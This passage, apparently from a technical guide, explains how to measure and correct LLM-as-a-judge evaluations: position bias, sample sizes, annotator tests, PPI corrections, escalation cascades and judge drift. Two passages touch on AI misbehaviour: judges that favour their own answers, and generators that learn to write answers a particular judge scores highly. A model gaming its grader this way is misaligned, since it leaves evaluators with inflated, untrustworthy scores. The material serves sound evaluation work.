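A pairwise judge should grade every pair in both orders. Zhu and colleagues count how often the verdict moves towards whichever answer comes first and how often it moves towards whichever comes second, including moves between a win and a tie. The sum of the two is the share of unstable verdicts, and the difference is the net bias:

| Judge | Towards the first answer | Towards the second answer | Unstable verdicts | Net bias |
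|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.1% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 2.0 points |
| JudgeLM-33B | 5.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% | 2.5 points |
| JudgeLM-7B, scores first | 19.8% | 6.7% | 26.6% | 13.1 points |
| JudgeLM-7B, reasons first | 15.1% | 10.6% | 25.6% | 4.5 points |

The last two rows, from versions trained on 3,500 examples, show why a team needs both numbers. Writing the reasons first cut the net bias by two thirds, but almost as many verdicts still depended on the order of the answers. The net bias fell because the flips were split more evenly between favoring the first answer and favoring the second.

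Swapping the order of the answers can reveal position bias that rerunning an identical prompt would miss, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested both ways, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also had the worst position bias.

Swapping the order of the answers matters most on hard pairs. Among the same 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that flipped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 8% to 25%. That model also ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that does well on one public benchmark still needs to be tested on one's own data.

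### Why high agreement can hide a wrong ranking

Teams often use a judge to decide which of two systems is better, and a judge that is right about most items can still pick the wrong system. Suppose people compare systems A and B on 100 questions and prefer A on 53 and B on 47. The judge agrees with them on 90 questions. If people preferred A on the other 10, the judge prefers A on only 43 questions and B on 57, so it picks B.

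A judge with 80% agreement could rank the systems better. If it makes 10 mistakes in each direction, they cancel out and its count is 53 to 47, the same as the people's. Item agreement doesn't measure whether the mistakes favour one system, which is what matters for a ranking. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when two systems are close, which is also when judges agree least with people.

GPT-4 had 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, but it gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did. Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate about 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to prove that the models favour themselves, and the overall pattern of win rates was close to the human one. Still, a shift of that size would decide the result between two systems a few points apart.

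To check the ranking, a team computes each system's average score under the cheap judge, the stronger judge and people, and compares the three orders. Kendall's tau summarises how well two orders match:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both judges put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. With five systems there are ten pairs, so a single reversal gives a tau of 0.8. That sounds good, but if the reversed pair is the top two, the team will choose the wrong system. It helps to look at each close pair separately, and to repeat the ranking on random resamples of the questions to see how often the order changes.

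The How2Judge paper reports part of this check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus rescored the same answers, which came from GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The scores varied, but all three judges ranked the models in the same order as How2Judge. That is good evidence against teacher preference bias in this ranking, because two of the three have no connection with How2Judge's teacher.

It doesn't rule out a preference that all four judges share. In early experiments, the team found that longer rewrites of instructions could score higher even when the content stayed the same, so they controlled the length of the answers. Only a human ranking would show whether some shared preference remains. With 200 labels spread over ten systems, each system would have 20, and a pass rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points. If the budget for human labels is small, it is better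 spent on the two or three systems whose order matters.

### How many items to label

For an agreement rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 85% agreement this gives:

| Items | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.9 points |
| 100 | ±7.0 points |
| 200 | ±4.9 points |
| 400 | ±3.5 points |
| 900 | ±2.3 points |

Each group the team reports has its own margin of error. If 400 items are split evenly among eight generators, each generator has 50, so one with 75% agreement would be hard to tell apart from one with 85%. Answers to the same question also tend to succeed or fail together, so 400 verdicts on 80 questions contain less information than 400 verdicts on 400 questions.

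Detecting a change takes more items than measuring a level. To compare two independent samples with true agreement rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% therefore takes 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 items in each sample. At \$18 an item, each sample would cost about \$16,000.

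Comparing two judges takes fewer items when both grade the same ones, because items on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference in their accuracy. If exactly one judge is right on 10% of items, about 310 items are enough to detect a five-point difference. A team that re-tests a judge on a fixed set needs fewer items for the same reason.

### Whether the stronger judge is good enough

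A bigger and more expensive model isn't automatically a better standard. The stronger judge should at least be closer to people than the cheap one is. For two-way verdicts, only the items on which they disagree affect that comparison, so a team can run both models on thousands of answers and have people label just the disagreements. (Shared mistakes stay hidden, so this can't replace the full human sample.)

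GPT-5 and How2Judge disagreed on 19 of the 200 items, and people sided with GPT-5 on 12 of them. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 36% of the time. GPT-5 is probably the better judge, but 200 items are too few to show it.

#### The alternative annotator test

A stricter requirement is that the stronger judge could take the place of one of the people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test that needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 items:

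1. Leave out one person, and measure on each item how well that person and the model each match the remaining people.
2. Compute the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, $\rho^h$. Items on which they do equally well count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
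4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. This choice can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the model does better than one person on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75, so that $\rho^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h$ is 0.90. The model clearly wins with an allowance of 0.2 (*t* = −3.0) but not with 0.1 (*t* = −1.0). A model that passes against experts may therefore be noticeably worse than they are, but cheap enough to be worth using.

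Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, took the test on ten datasets. With plain instructions, none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. When four worked examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on SummEval, which left MT-Bench as the only dataset where no model passed with any prompt tried. This casts doubt on the many papers that cite MT-Bench as proof that models can replace human judges. But the MT-Bench items had only about two labels each, so leaving one person out left a single person to compare with, and even a model as good as the people could fail with so little data.

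The test requires the same few people to label all or most of the items, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their version draws random samples of items, picks several human labels for each item, and replaces one label with the model's. It then compares the agreement within the mixed group, $R_m$, with the agreement within the all-human group, $R_h$. With the default settings, the model passes if

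$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

holds in at least about 95% of the samples. In other words, swapping in the model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If people's agreement is 0.59, as for How2Judge's labels, the mixed group has to stay above about 0.55.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each model used the best of five prompting methods for it. The higher number is somewhat generous, because trying five methods gives a model five chances to pass by luck. Results depended mostly on the task, so a model that passes on someone else's data may not pass on a team's own. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The test makes little sense when people barely agree with each other, and Omar and colleagues recommend it only where agreement between people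 is at least 0.2.

A model can pass the test and still match a minority of the group poorly, because the test compares it with a typical member. A team can also run either test on the cheaper judge. If that judge passes on a representative sample, the team may not need the stronger one for that task.

#### Second-level judges

In a 2026 experiment, Biskupski and Kleber had six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B, grade answers and then review their own verdicts, with the original verdict and explanation in the prompt. Nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse after the review. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost about 0.01 in average F1 score, and Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B lost the most. Biskupski and Kleber concluded that second-level judges are "largely ineffective", but they didn't test checking a cheap judge with another model.

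A model that reviews its own work still has the same blind spots, and its first verdict may sway it. The experiment therefore supports back-testing with a different model that grades each answer from scratch. It provides no evidence about how well a more capable model catches a cheaper one's mistakes.

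## Correcting and escalating the cheap judge's verdicts

A team that has measured its cheap judge's mistakes can use the results to correct the judge's average scores. It can also send the judge's least certain verdicts to a stronger judge or to people. Correcting the averages is mainly useful for comparing generators, because it doesn't change individual verdicts. Escalation can change them, which matters when someone acts on each verdict, for example by blocking an answer.

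### Correcting a pass rate

For a judge that passes or fails each answer, sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. A good answer here is one that people would pass.

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.95, the specificity is 0.75, and the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. Some of those passes went to good answers and some to bad ones. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the observed pass rate is

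$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In the example, the corrected pass rate is 0.35 / 0.70, or 50%. As a check, 5,000 good answers and 5,000 bad ones would produce 4,750 and 1,250 passes, a total of 6,000, which matches the judge's 60% pass rate. The judge grades 85% of the answers correctly, but its pass rate is ten points too high.

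Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They point out that the same judge can overstate the pass rates of weak generators and understate those of strong ones. The judge in the example overstates any true pass rate below 83% and understates any above it.

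The denominator, 0.70 here, is called Youden's J. The difference the judge measures is the true difference multiplied by J, so a true improvement of ten points shows up as seven. If J is zero, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, and no correction is possible.

### How precise the corrected figure is

The sensitivity and specificity have to come from an audit, a sample of judged answers that people label as well. A confidence interval for the corrected rate therefore has to include the uncertainty in the audit. Lee and colleagues use this approximate variance:

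$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers the judge graded, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the audit. (Their published interval also makes a small adjustment to each rate, which helps when the audit is small.)

With 100 good and 100 bad answers in the audit, the corrected rate in the example is 50%, with a 95% margin of ±6.9 points. Almost all of that margin comes from the audit. Grading a million more answers with the cheap judge would only reduce it to ±6.8 points.

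But if the team ignored the judge and averaged people's labels on those 200 answers, the margin would also be ±6.9 points, so the judge has added nothing. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for the correction to do better than human labels alone, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, such a judge helps when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%.

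None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which the paper describes as an easier case.

In simulations with 200 audited answers, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to tell similar models apart.

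A team can narrow the interval a little by auditing more of whichever kind of answer, good or bad, contributes the most uncertainty. In the example, auditing 120 bad answers and 80 good ones would reduce the margin to ±6.6. This is awkward in practice because nobody knows which answers are bad until people have labelled them. The team could use the cheap judge's verdicts to choose answers, but this would distort the measured error rates unless the team reweighted the sample.

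### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, gets more out of the same audit. It takes the cheap judge's average over all the ungraded-by-people answers and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the audited ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $s$ is the human verdict, $N$ is the number of answers that only the judge has graded and $n$ is now the size of the audit. If the judge passes 60% of the audited answers and people pass 50%, the average difference is −10 points, and the estimate is 60 − 10 = 50%.

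The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde{s})}{n}$$

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. In the example, the judge wrongly passes 12.5% of all answers and wrongly fails 2.5%, so the variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.10² = 0.14, and the margin is ±5.3 points.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

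$$\hat\theta_{\lambda} = \bar{s}_{\mathrm{audit}} + \lambda\,(\bar{\tilde{s}}_{\mathrm{all}} - \bar{\tilde{s}}_{\mathrm{audit}})$$

Bars mark averages. If $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate is the human average on the audit, and if it is 1, the estimate is ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's, and here it is about 0.71. For a poor judge, $\lambda$ is near zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels instead of becoming unstable.

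These are the results for the example, with 200 random answers audited and 10,000 more graded by the judge alone:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60% | ±1.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| PPI | 50% | ±5.3 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±4.9 points |

The raw score has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is far from the true value. PPI does better than the older correction because it also uses the pass rate in the audit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that in large samples PPI always has the smaller variance of the two, and that the best method in its comparison is equivalent to PPI++ with the right $\lambda$.

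PPI also works directly on numerical scores. If a judge averages 7.4 out of 10 over all answers, and on the audited ones it averages 7.3 while people average 6.9, PPI subtracts the 0.4 difference to get a corrected score of 7.0. The older correction needs an error rate for every combination of true and judged grade, so a six-point scale requires a six-by-six table.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, cautions that the usual confidence interval is less reliable when the audit is small. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) is an alternative. The paper also cautions that the interval is valid only if the audit size is fixed in advance, so a team that keeps adding labels until the result looks clear will be overconfident.

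The audit labels can come from a stronger judge instead of people, and the arithmetic is the same. But the result is then an estimate of the verdicts the stronger judge would have given on all the answers, including its mistakes.

### Why old error rates can't be reused

Auditing one generator and applying the same correction to the next saves expensive labels, but the corrected estimate can be wrong if the judge's error rates change. Suppose that 50% of a newer generator's answers are good, the same as for the old one, but its bad answers are more convincing, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The judge now passes 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 65% of answers. The old correction turns this into 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%, when the true share of good answers is still 50%.

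The team would conclude that the new generator is seven points better. The raw scores showed a gap of only five points, so the correction has made the comparison worse. Dividing by J is meant to restore real differences that the judge's errors shrink, but it also enlarges any difference caused by a change in those errors.

The next table shows the results of applying the old audit to two new generators. The first is truly better, and the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on it as before. The second produces the more convincing bad answers.

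| Generator | True pass rate | Raw judge score | Old sensitivity and specificity | Old average error (PPI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Better, same error rates | 70% | 74% | 70% | 64% |
| Equally good, specificity 0.65 | 50% | 65% | 57% | 55% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because of cases like the middle row, where only the share of good answers has changed. PPI fails there because the judge's average error depends on how many answers are good. Both methods fail in the bottom row, and only a new audit can fix that.

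Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe real case. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives the true marks. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
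|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

No correction formula helps much when the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, as was the case with Gemma's answers. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction picked the wrong model with high confidence. PPI++ picked the right model but exaggerated that model's lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

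Fiedler recommends reporting J for each generator, with an interval, and the difference between generators. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but a small one doesn't mean that sharing them is safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

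A team can lower the risk by measuring error rates separately for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones, as Lee and colleagues suggest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. Separate error rates should help if a new generator differs from the old one only in writing more long answers, but they won't help if it makes a new kind of mistake.

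More grading by the cheap judge can't replace the audit either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias toward certain styles of presentation. If long answers keep winning, they may be better, or the judge may be biased toward length. Any method meant to remove the bias without outside labels relies on an assumption about which explanation is right.

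### How many labels a judge can save

In the running example, PPI++ made 200 human labels as informative as about 400, which is close to a general limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the generator it grades, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels.

The proof works through the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and people's. However many answers the judge grades, $n$ human labels can't be worth more than

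$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues then showed that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 whenever

$$0.5 \le A \le b$$

where $A$ is the judge's agreement with people and $b$ is the generator's true pass rate. Putting 0.5 into the first formula gives $2n$.

Suppose 90% of a generator's answers are good, and a judge passes 90% of the good ones and fails 70% of the bad ones. The judge is right 88% of the time, but $\rho^2$ is only 0.24, so adding its verdicts to 200 human labels is worth at most about 264 human labels. The judge makes more mistakes than the generator, so a fail is weak evidence that an answer is bad.

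The theorem assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, an audit drawn at random from the same answers, and a method that uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions. It also treats the judge's agreement and the generator's pass rate as comparable measures of ability, which makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Often it isn't, because a judge with a reference answer has a much easier job than the generator, and a judge trained on plenty of data for one narrow task may too.

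For PPI, the limit loosens as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, each label could replace up to four labels used without PPI, but the actual reduction can be much smaller. In the running example, the judge misjudges 15% of answers and the generator gets 50% wrong, which puts the ceiling at almost seven, but PPI only halves the number of labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the best possible saving on existing data. The saving was below a factor of two for each of the six models in MT-Bench when GPT-4 was the judge. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat, but it was still under a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

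A cheap judge can therefore halve a labelling budget, but it can't cut the number of labels from 2,000 to 50 if the score for a new and capable generator has to be accurate.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

CascadedEval, the method that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 after finding that fine-tuned judges did badly on unfamiliar data, is an early example of escalation. It measures how spread out the judge's probabilities are as it writes each token:

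$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $T$ is the length of the judgment and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. If only two tokens are possible and the judge gives them 0.99 and 0.01, that position adds 0.06 to the sum. If it gives them 0.5 each, the position adds 0.69. Huang and colleagues then subtract the same quantity for the judge's base model, to isolate the confidence that came from the training as a judge.

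The half of the items with the least confident verdicts goes to GPT-4. These are the averages over four test sets:

| | Alone | With half sent to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.7% | 77.5% |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | 78.9% | |

Sending a random half of JudgeLM's items to GPT-4 would have produced about 74.3%. Choosing the half by confidence instead added three points, which brought the result within 1.4 points of GPT-4's at half the cost.

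Errors remained in the half of the verdicts left with the cheap judge. JudgeLM's confident verdicts were wrong on 8% of the safety test, 11% of its own test, 20% of PandaLM's and 44% of Auto-J's. GPT-4 was itself wrong on 43% of Auto-J's test, so escalating the confident verdicts there might not have corrected many errors. But the method used the same 50% cut-off on every test and gave users no way to see that the confident verdicts were much less reliable on some tests than on others.

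PAJAMA's programs can likewise hand uncertain pairs to a language model, and the cut-off there raises the same question.

### Choosing the cut-off with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the cut-off from human labels, so that the verdicts above it reach a target agreement. The user picks a tolerated rate of disagreement $\alpha$ and a small risk $\delta$. The method then finds a confidence threshold $\lambda$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

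$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The procedure starts with a very high threshold and a set of about 500 human-labelled pairs. At each step, it counts the pairs above the threshold and how many of them the judge labels differently from people, then computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It keeps lowering the threshold as long as the bound does not exceed $\alpha$.

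Suppose the user tolerates 15% disagreement and a 10% risk of exceeding that limit. At one threshold, 200 pairs qualify and the judge is wrong on 20. The observed rate is 10% and the upper bound is about 13%, so the threshold is acceptable. At a lower threshold, 300 pairs qualify and the judge is wrong on 39. The observed rate of 13% is below the limit, but the upper bound is about 16%, so the method keeps the higher threshold.

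The bound makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues aimed for 85% agreement on Chatbot Arena and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits:

| Method | Runs that reached 85% | Pairs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed error rate | 54% | 61% |
| Cascade, threshold set by the upper bound | 91% | 63% |

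In the cascade, Mistral-7B judges first, pairs on which its confidence is too low go to GPT-3.5, and those on which GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low go to GPT-4. Each model has its own confidence threshold, tested on the labelled pairs that the earlier models passed on. Each of the three models is allowed a $\delta/3$ chance of missing the target, so the chance that any of them misses it is at most $\delta$. GPT-4 produced only 17.5% of the final verdicts.

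The method needs a confidence score that falls as mistakes become more common, but the models' own probabilities were badly overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and average the probabilities. This cut GPT-4's calibration error by more than half on one dataset.

With five prompts per pair, the cascade in the table cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about each pair. With one prompt, it cost 0.66 times as much and still reached the target in 90% of runs, while giving verdicts on 61% of pairs.

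Fine-tuned judges may need a different confidence score, because examples in the prompt can worsen their performance, as happened with JudgeLM. The guarantee holds with any reasonable score, but a poor one leaves more pairs without a verdict.

#### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers only the pairs that receive a verdict, and with the 85% target, 37% of pairs received none. In a separate check with a 90% target, people also found the skipped pairs harder, agreeing with the majority 82% of the time compared with 90% on the rest. Dorner and colleagues warn that dropping the skipped pairs can bias a team's scores if the judge abstains more often on one generator's answers than on another's. It is safest to have people label the skipped pairs, or at least a random sample of them.

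The agreement rate is also an average over all the pairs with verdicts. It can be 85% overall but 60% on medical questions if those are rare, so a team that cares about medical questions has to set a separate threshold for them.

The most serious limitation is that the method assumes new items come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting the thresholds on answers from some models and judging answers from others. The cascade still reached 85% agreement in 91% of runs, although it gave verdicts on only 55% of pairs. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild because both groups of models came from the same Chatbot Arena dataset.

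The running example shows how a larger change could break the guarantee. On the old generator, 4,750 of the judge's 6,000 passes are right, or 79%. On the new one, 4,750 of 6,500 are right, or 73%. A guarantee that at least 75% of passes are right would hold for the old generator but not the new one, even if the judge's confidence did not change.

### Why confident mistakes need a random audit

A cascade escalates an item only when the cheap judge's confidence is low, so an item it gets wrong with high confidence never reaches a stronger judge.

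Suppose the judge in the running example is unsure about 2,000 of its 10,000 verdicts, and its 1,500 mistakes fall like this:

| Verdicts | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 uncertain | 500 | 100 | 30% |
| 8,000 confident | 750 | 150 | 11% |

Even a perfect stronger judge can correct only the 600 mistakes in the top row. The reported pass rate falls from 60% to 56%, but the true rate is 50%.

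Labels on the escalated items can't replace a random audit. The judge's pass rate on those items is 20 points too high. If the team treated them as a random sample and subtracted 20 points from the original 60%, it would get 40%, which is as far below the true rate as 60% is above it.

A random audit of the confident verdicts solves the problem. These verdicts make up 80% of the total, and their pass rate is 7.5 points too high. The team therefore subtracts 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 points from the estimated pass rate of 56% and gets 50%. With 200 audited answers, the margin of error is about ±3.8 points, narrower than the ±5.3 from PPI without escalation. In practice, stronger judges make mistakes too, so the audit should also include some of the escalated items.

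The audit matters even more when the new generator arrives, because its more convincing bad answers cause 500 extra wrong passes. If the judge is confident about all of them, the cascade still escalates 2,000 items, and the reported pass rate rises from 56% to 61%, which looks like an improvement. But the expected number of mistakes in a random audit of 200 confident verdicts rises from about 23 to 35, and correcting with the new audit brings the estimated pass rate back to 50%.

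Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, encountered this blind spot when testing ways to detect a drop in quality on a single topic. One rule called the stronger judge when the cheap judge's score was close to a boundary. It worked only by making so many calls that it cost almost 90% as much as using the stronger judge on everything. Another published rule never called the stronger judge when the cheap judge was too generous.

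Li's own rule starts from a fixed random sample and increases it when the stronger judge's earlier verdicts suggest a problem. It detected the fall at about a third of the cost of the first rule, but on the faintest changes it did no better than random sampling at a constant rate. Li also cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that choosing items by uncertainty is no better in the long run than a fixed random budget for estimating an average with PPI.

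A team can audit fewer verdicts as the judge improves, but it can't stop auditing altogether. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that only a perfect judge would let a team phase out human labels when ranking models. Preferences vary from person to person, so even a very accurate judge can't reproduce every individual choice.

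## Why an unchanged judge becomes less accurate

A fine-tuned judge with fixed weights keeps grading by what it learned in training. Its accuracy can fall because the models it grades write different answers, users ask different questions, or people change their minds about what makes an answer good. The models may also have learned to write answers that get high scores from that particular judge.

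Singh and colleagues made the most careful measurements of how new answers and new questions affect a judge. They tested how well judges trained on one generation of models could grade answers from the next.

### How the shelf-life study works

The study sorts nine open models by how often they solve problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B solve 17 to 26% of the problems on a single attempt. The other five, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solve 42 to 50%. The same split appears on MMLU-Pro, where the first group scores 34 to 43% and the second 56 to 69%.

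Singh and colleagues call the groups weak and strong generators and use them to represent older and newer models. The groups match model age only roughly, since Ministral 8B, a weak generator, came out a month after Qwen2.5 7B, a strong one.

Each test pair, like each training pair, contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator. The researchers trained three models as judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B), using supervised fine-tuning alone, DPO alone and both losses combined for each model. They trained one version of each judge on older answers and another on newer ones, with 70,000 examples per version for DeepScaleR and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro results cover only Ministral and Mistral.

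Each test set has 2,500 pairs, shown to the judges in both orders, and the scores below are consistent accuracy. The tests of older and newer answers use the same questions, so harder questions can't explain a lower score on newer answers. Using the same questions also excludes problems that none of the older generators solved. In real use, newer generators answer such problems, and those answers may be particularly hard to judge.

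### What the study measures

These are the scores of Mistral-24B, trained with DPO, on mathematics questions that were not in its training data:

| Version of the judge | Older answers | Newer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Trained on newer answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |

The study compares such scores in several ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
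\text{Future-proofing} &= \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{new}}(J_{\mathrm{old}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{old}}(J_{\mathrm{old}}) \\
\text{Refresh advantage} &= \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{new}}(J_{\mathrm{new}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{new}}(J_{\mathrm{old}}) \\
\text{Backward compatibility} &= \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{old}}(J_{\mathrm{new}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{old}}(J_{\mathrm{old}}) \\
\text{Question generalisation} &= \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{unseen}}(J) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{seen}}(J)
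\end{aligned}$$

Here $J_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the judge trained on older answers, $J_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the judge trained on newer answers, and the label under $\mathrm{Acc}$ gives the test set. For this judge, future-proofing is −3.2 points, the refresh advantage is +4.4 and backward compatibility is −2.3 (all calculated from unrounded values).

Question generalisation compares how well a judge grades new answers to questions from its training set with how well it grades answers to questions that were not in the training set. The judge trained on newer answers scored 79.1% on the training-set questions and 69.7% on the others, a drop of 9.4 points.

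The next table gives the same measures, in points, for all the mathematics judges. The last column is for judges trained and tested on newer answers.

| Judge | Training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | Question generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
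| Ministral 8B | Supervised | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | +0.6 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −5.5 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Supervised | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −9.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −10.2 |

With 2,500 pairs, each underlying score has a margin of error of about two points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. A single entry of one or two points is therefore weak evidence, but every judge did worse on newer answers and improved after retraining.

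### How much of the fall is due to age

In the future-proofing column, untrained models and trained judges both did worse on newer answers, by an average of 3.5 and 3.6 points respectively. Among the untrained models, Ministral fell from 33.8% to 29.1%, Llama by 3.0 points and Mistral-24B by 2.7. These models had no judge training that could go out of date, so the similar fall among trained judges may not be a sign that their training did.

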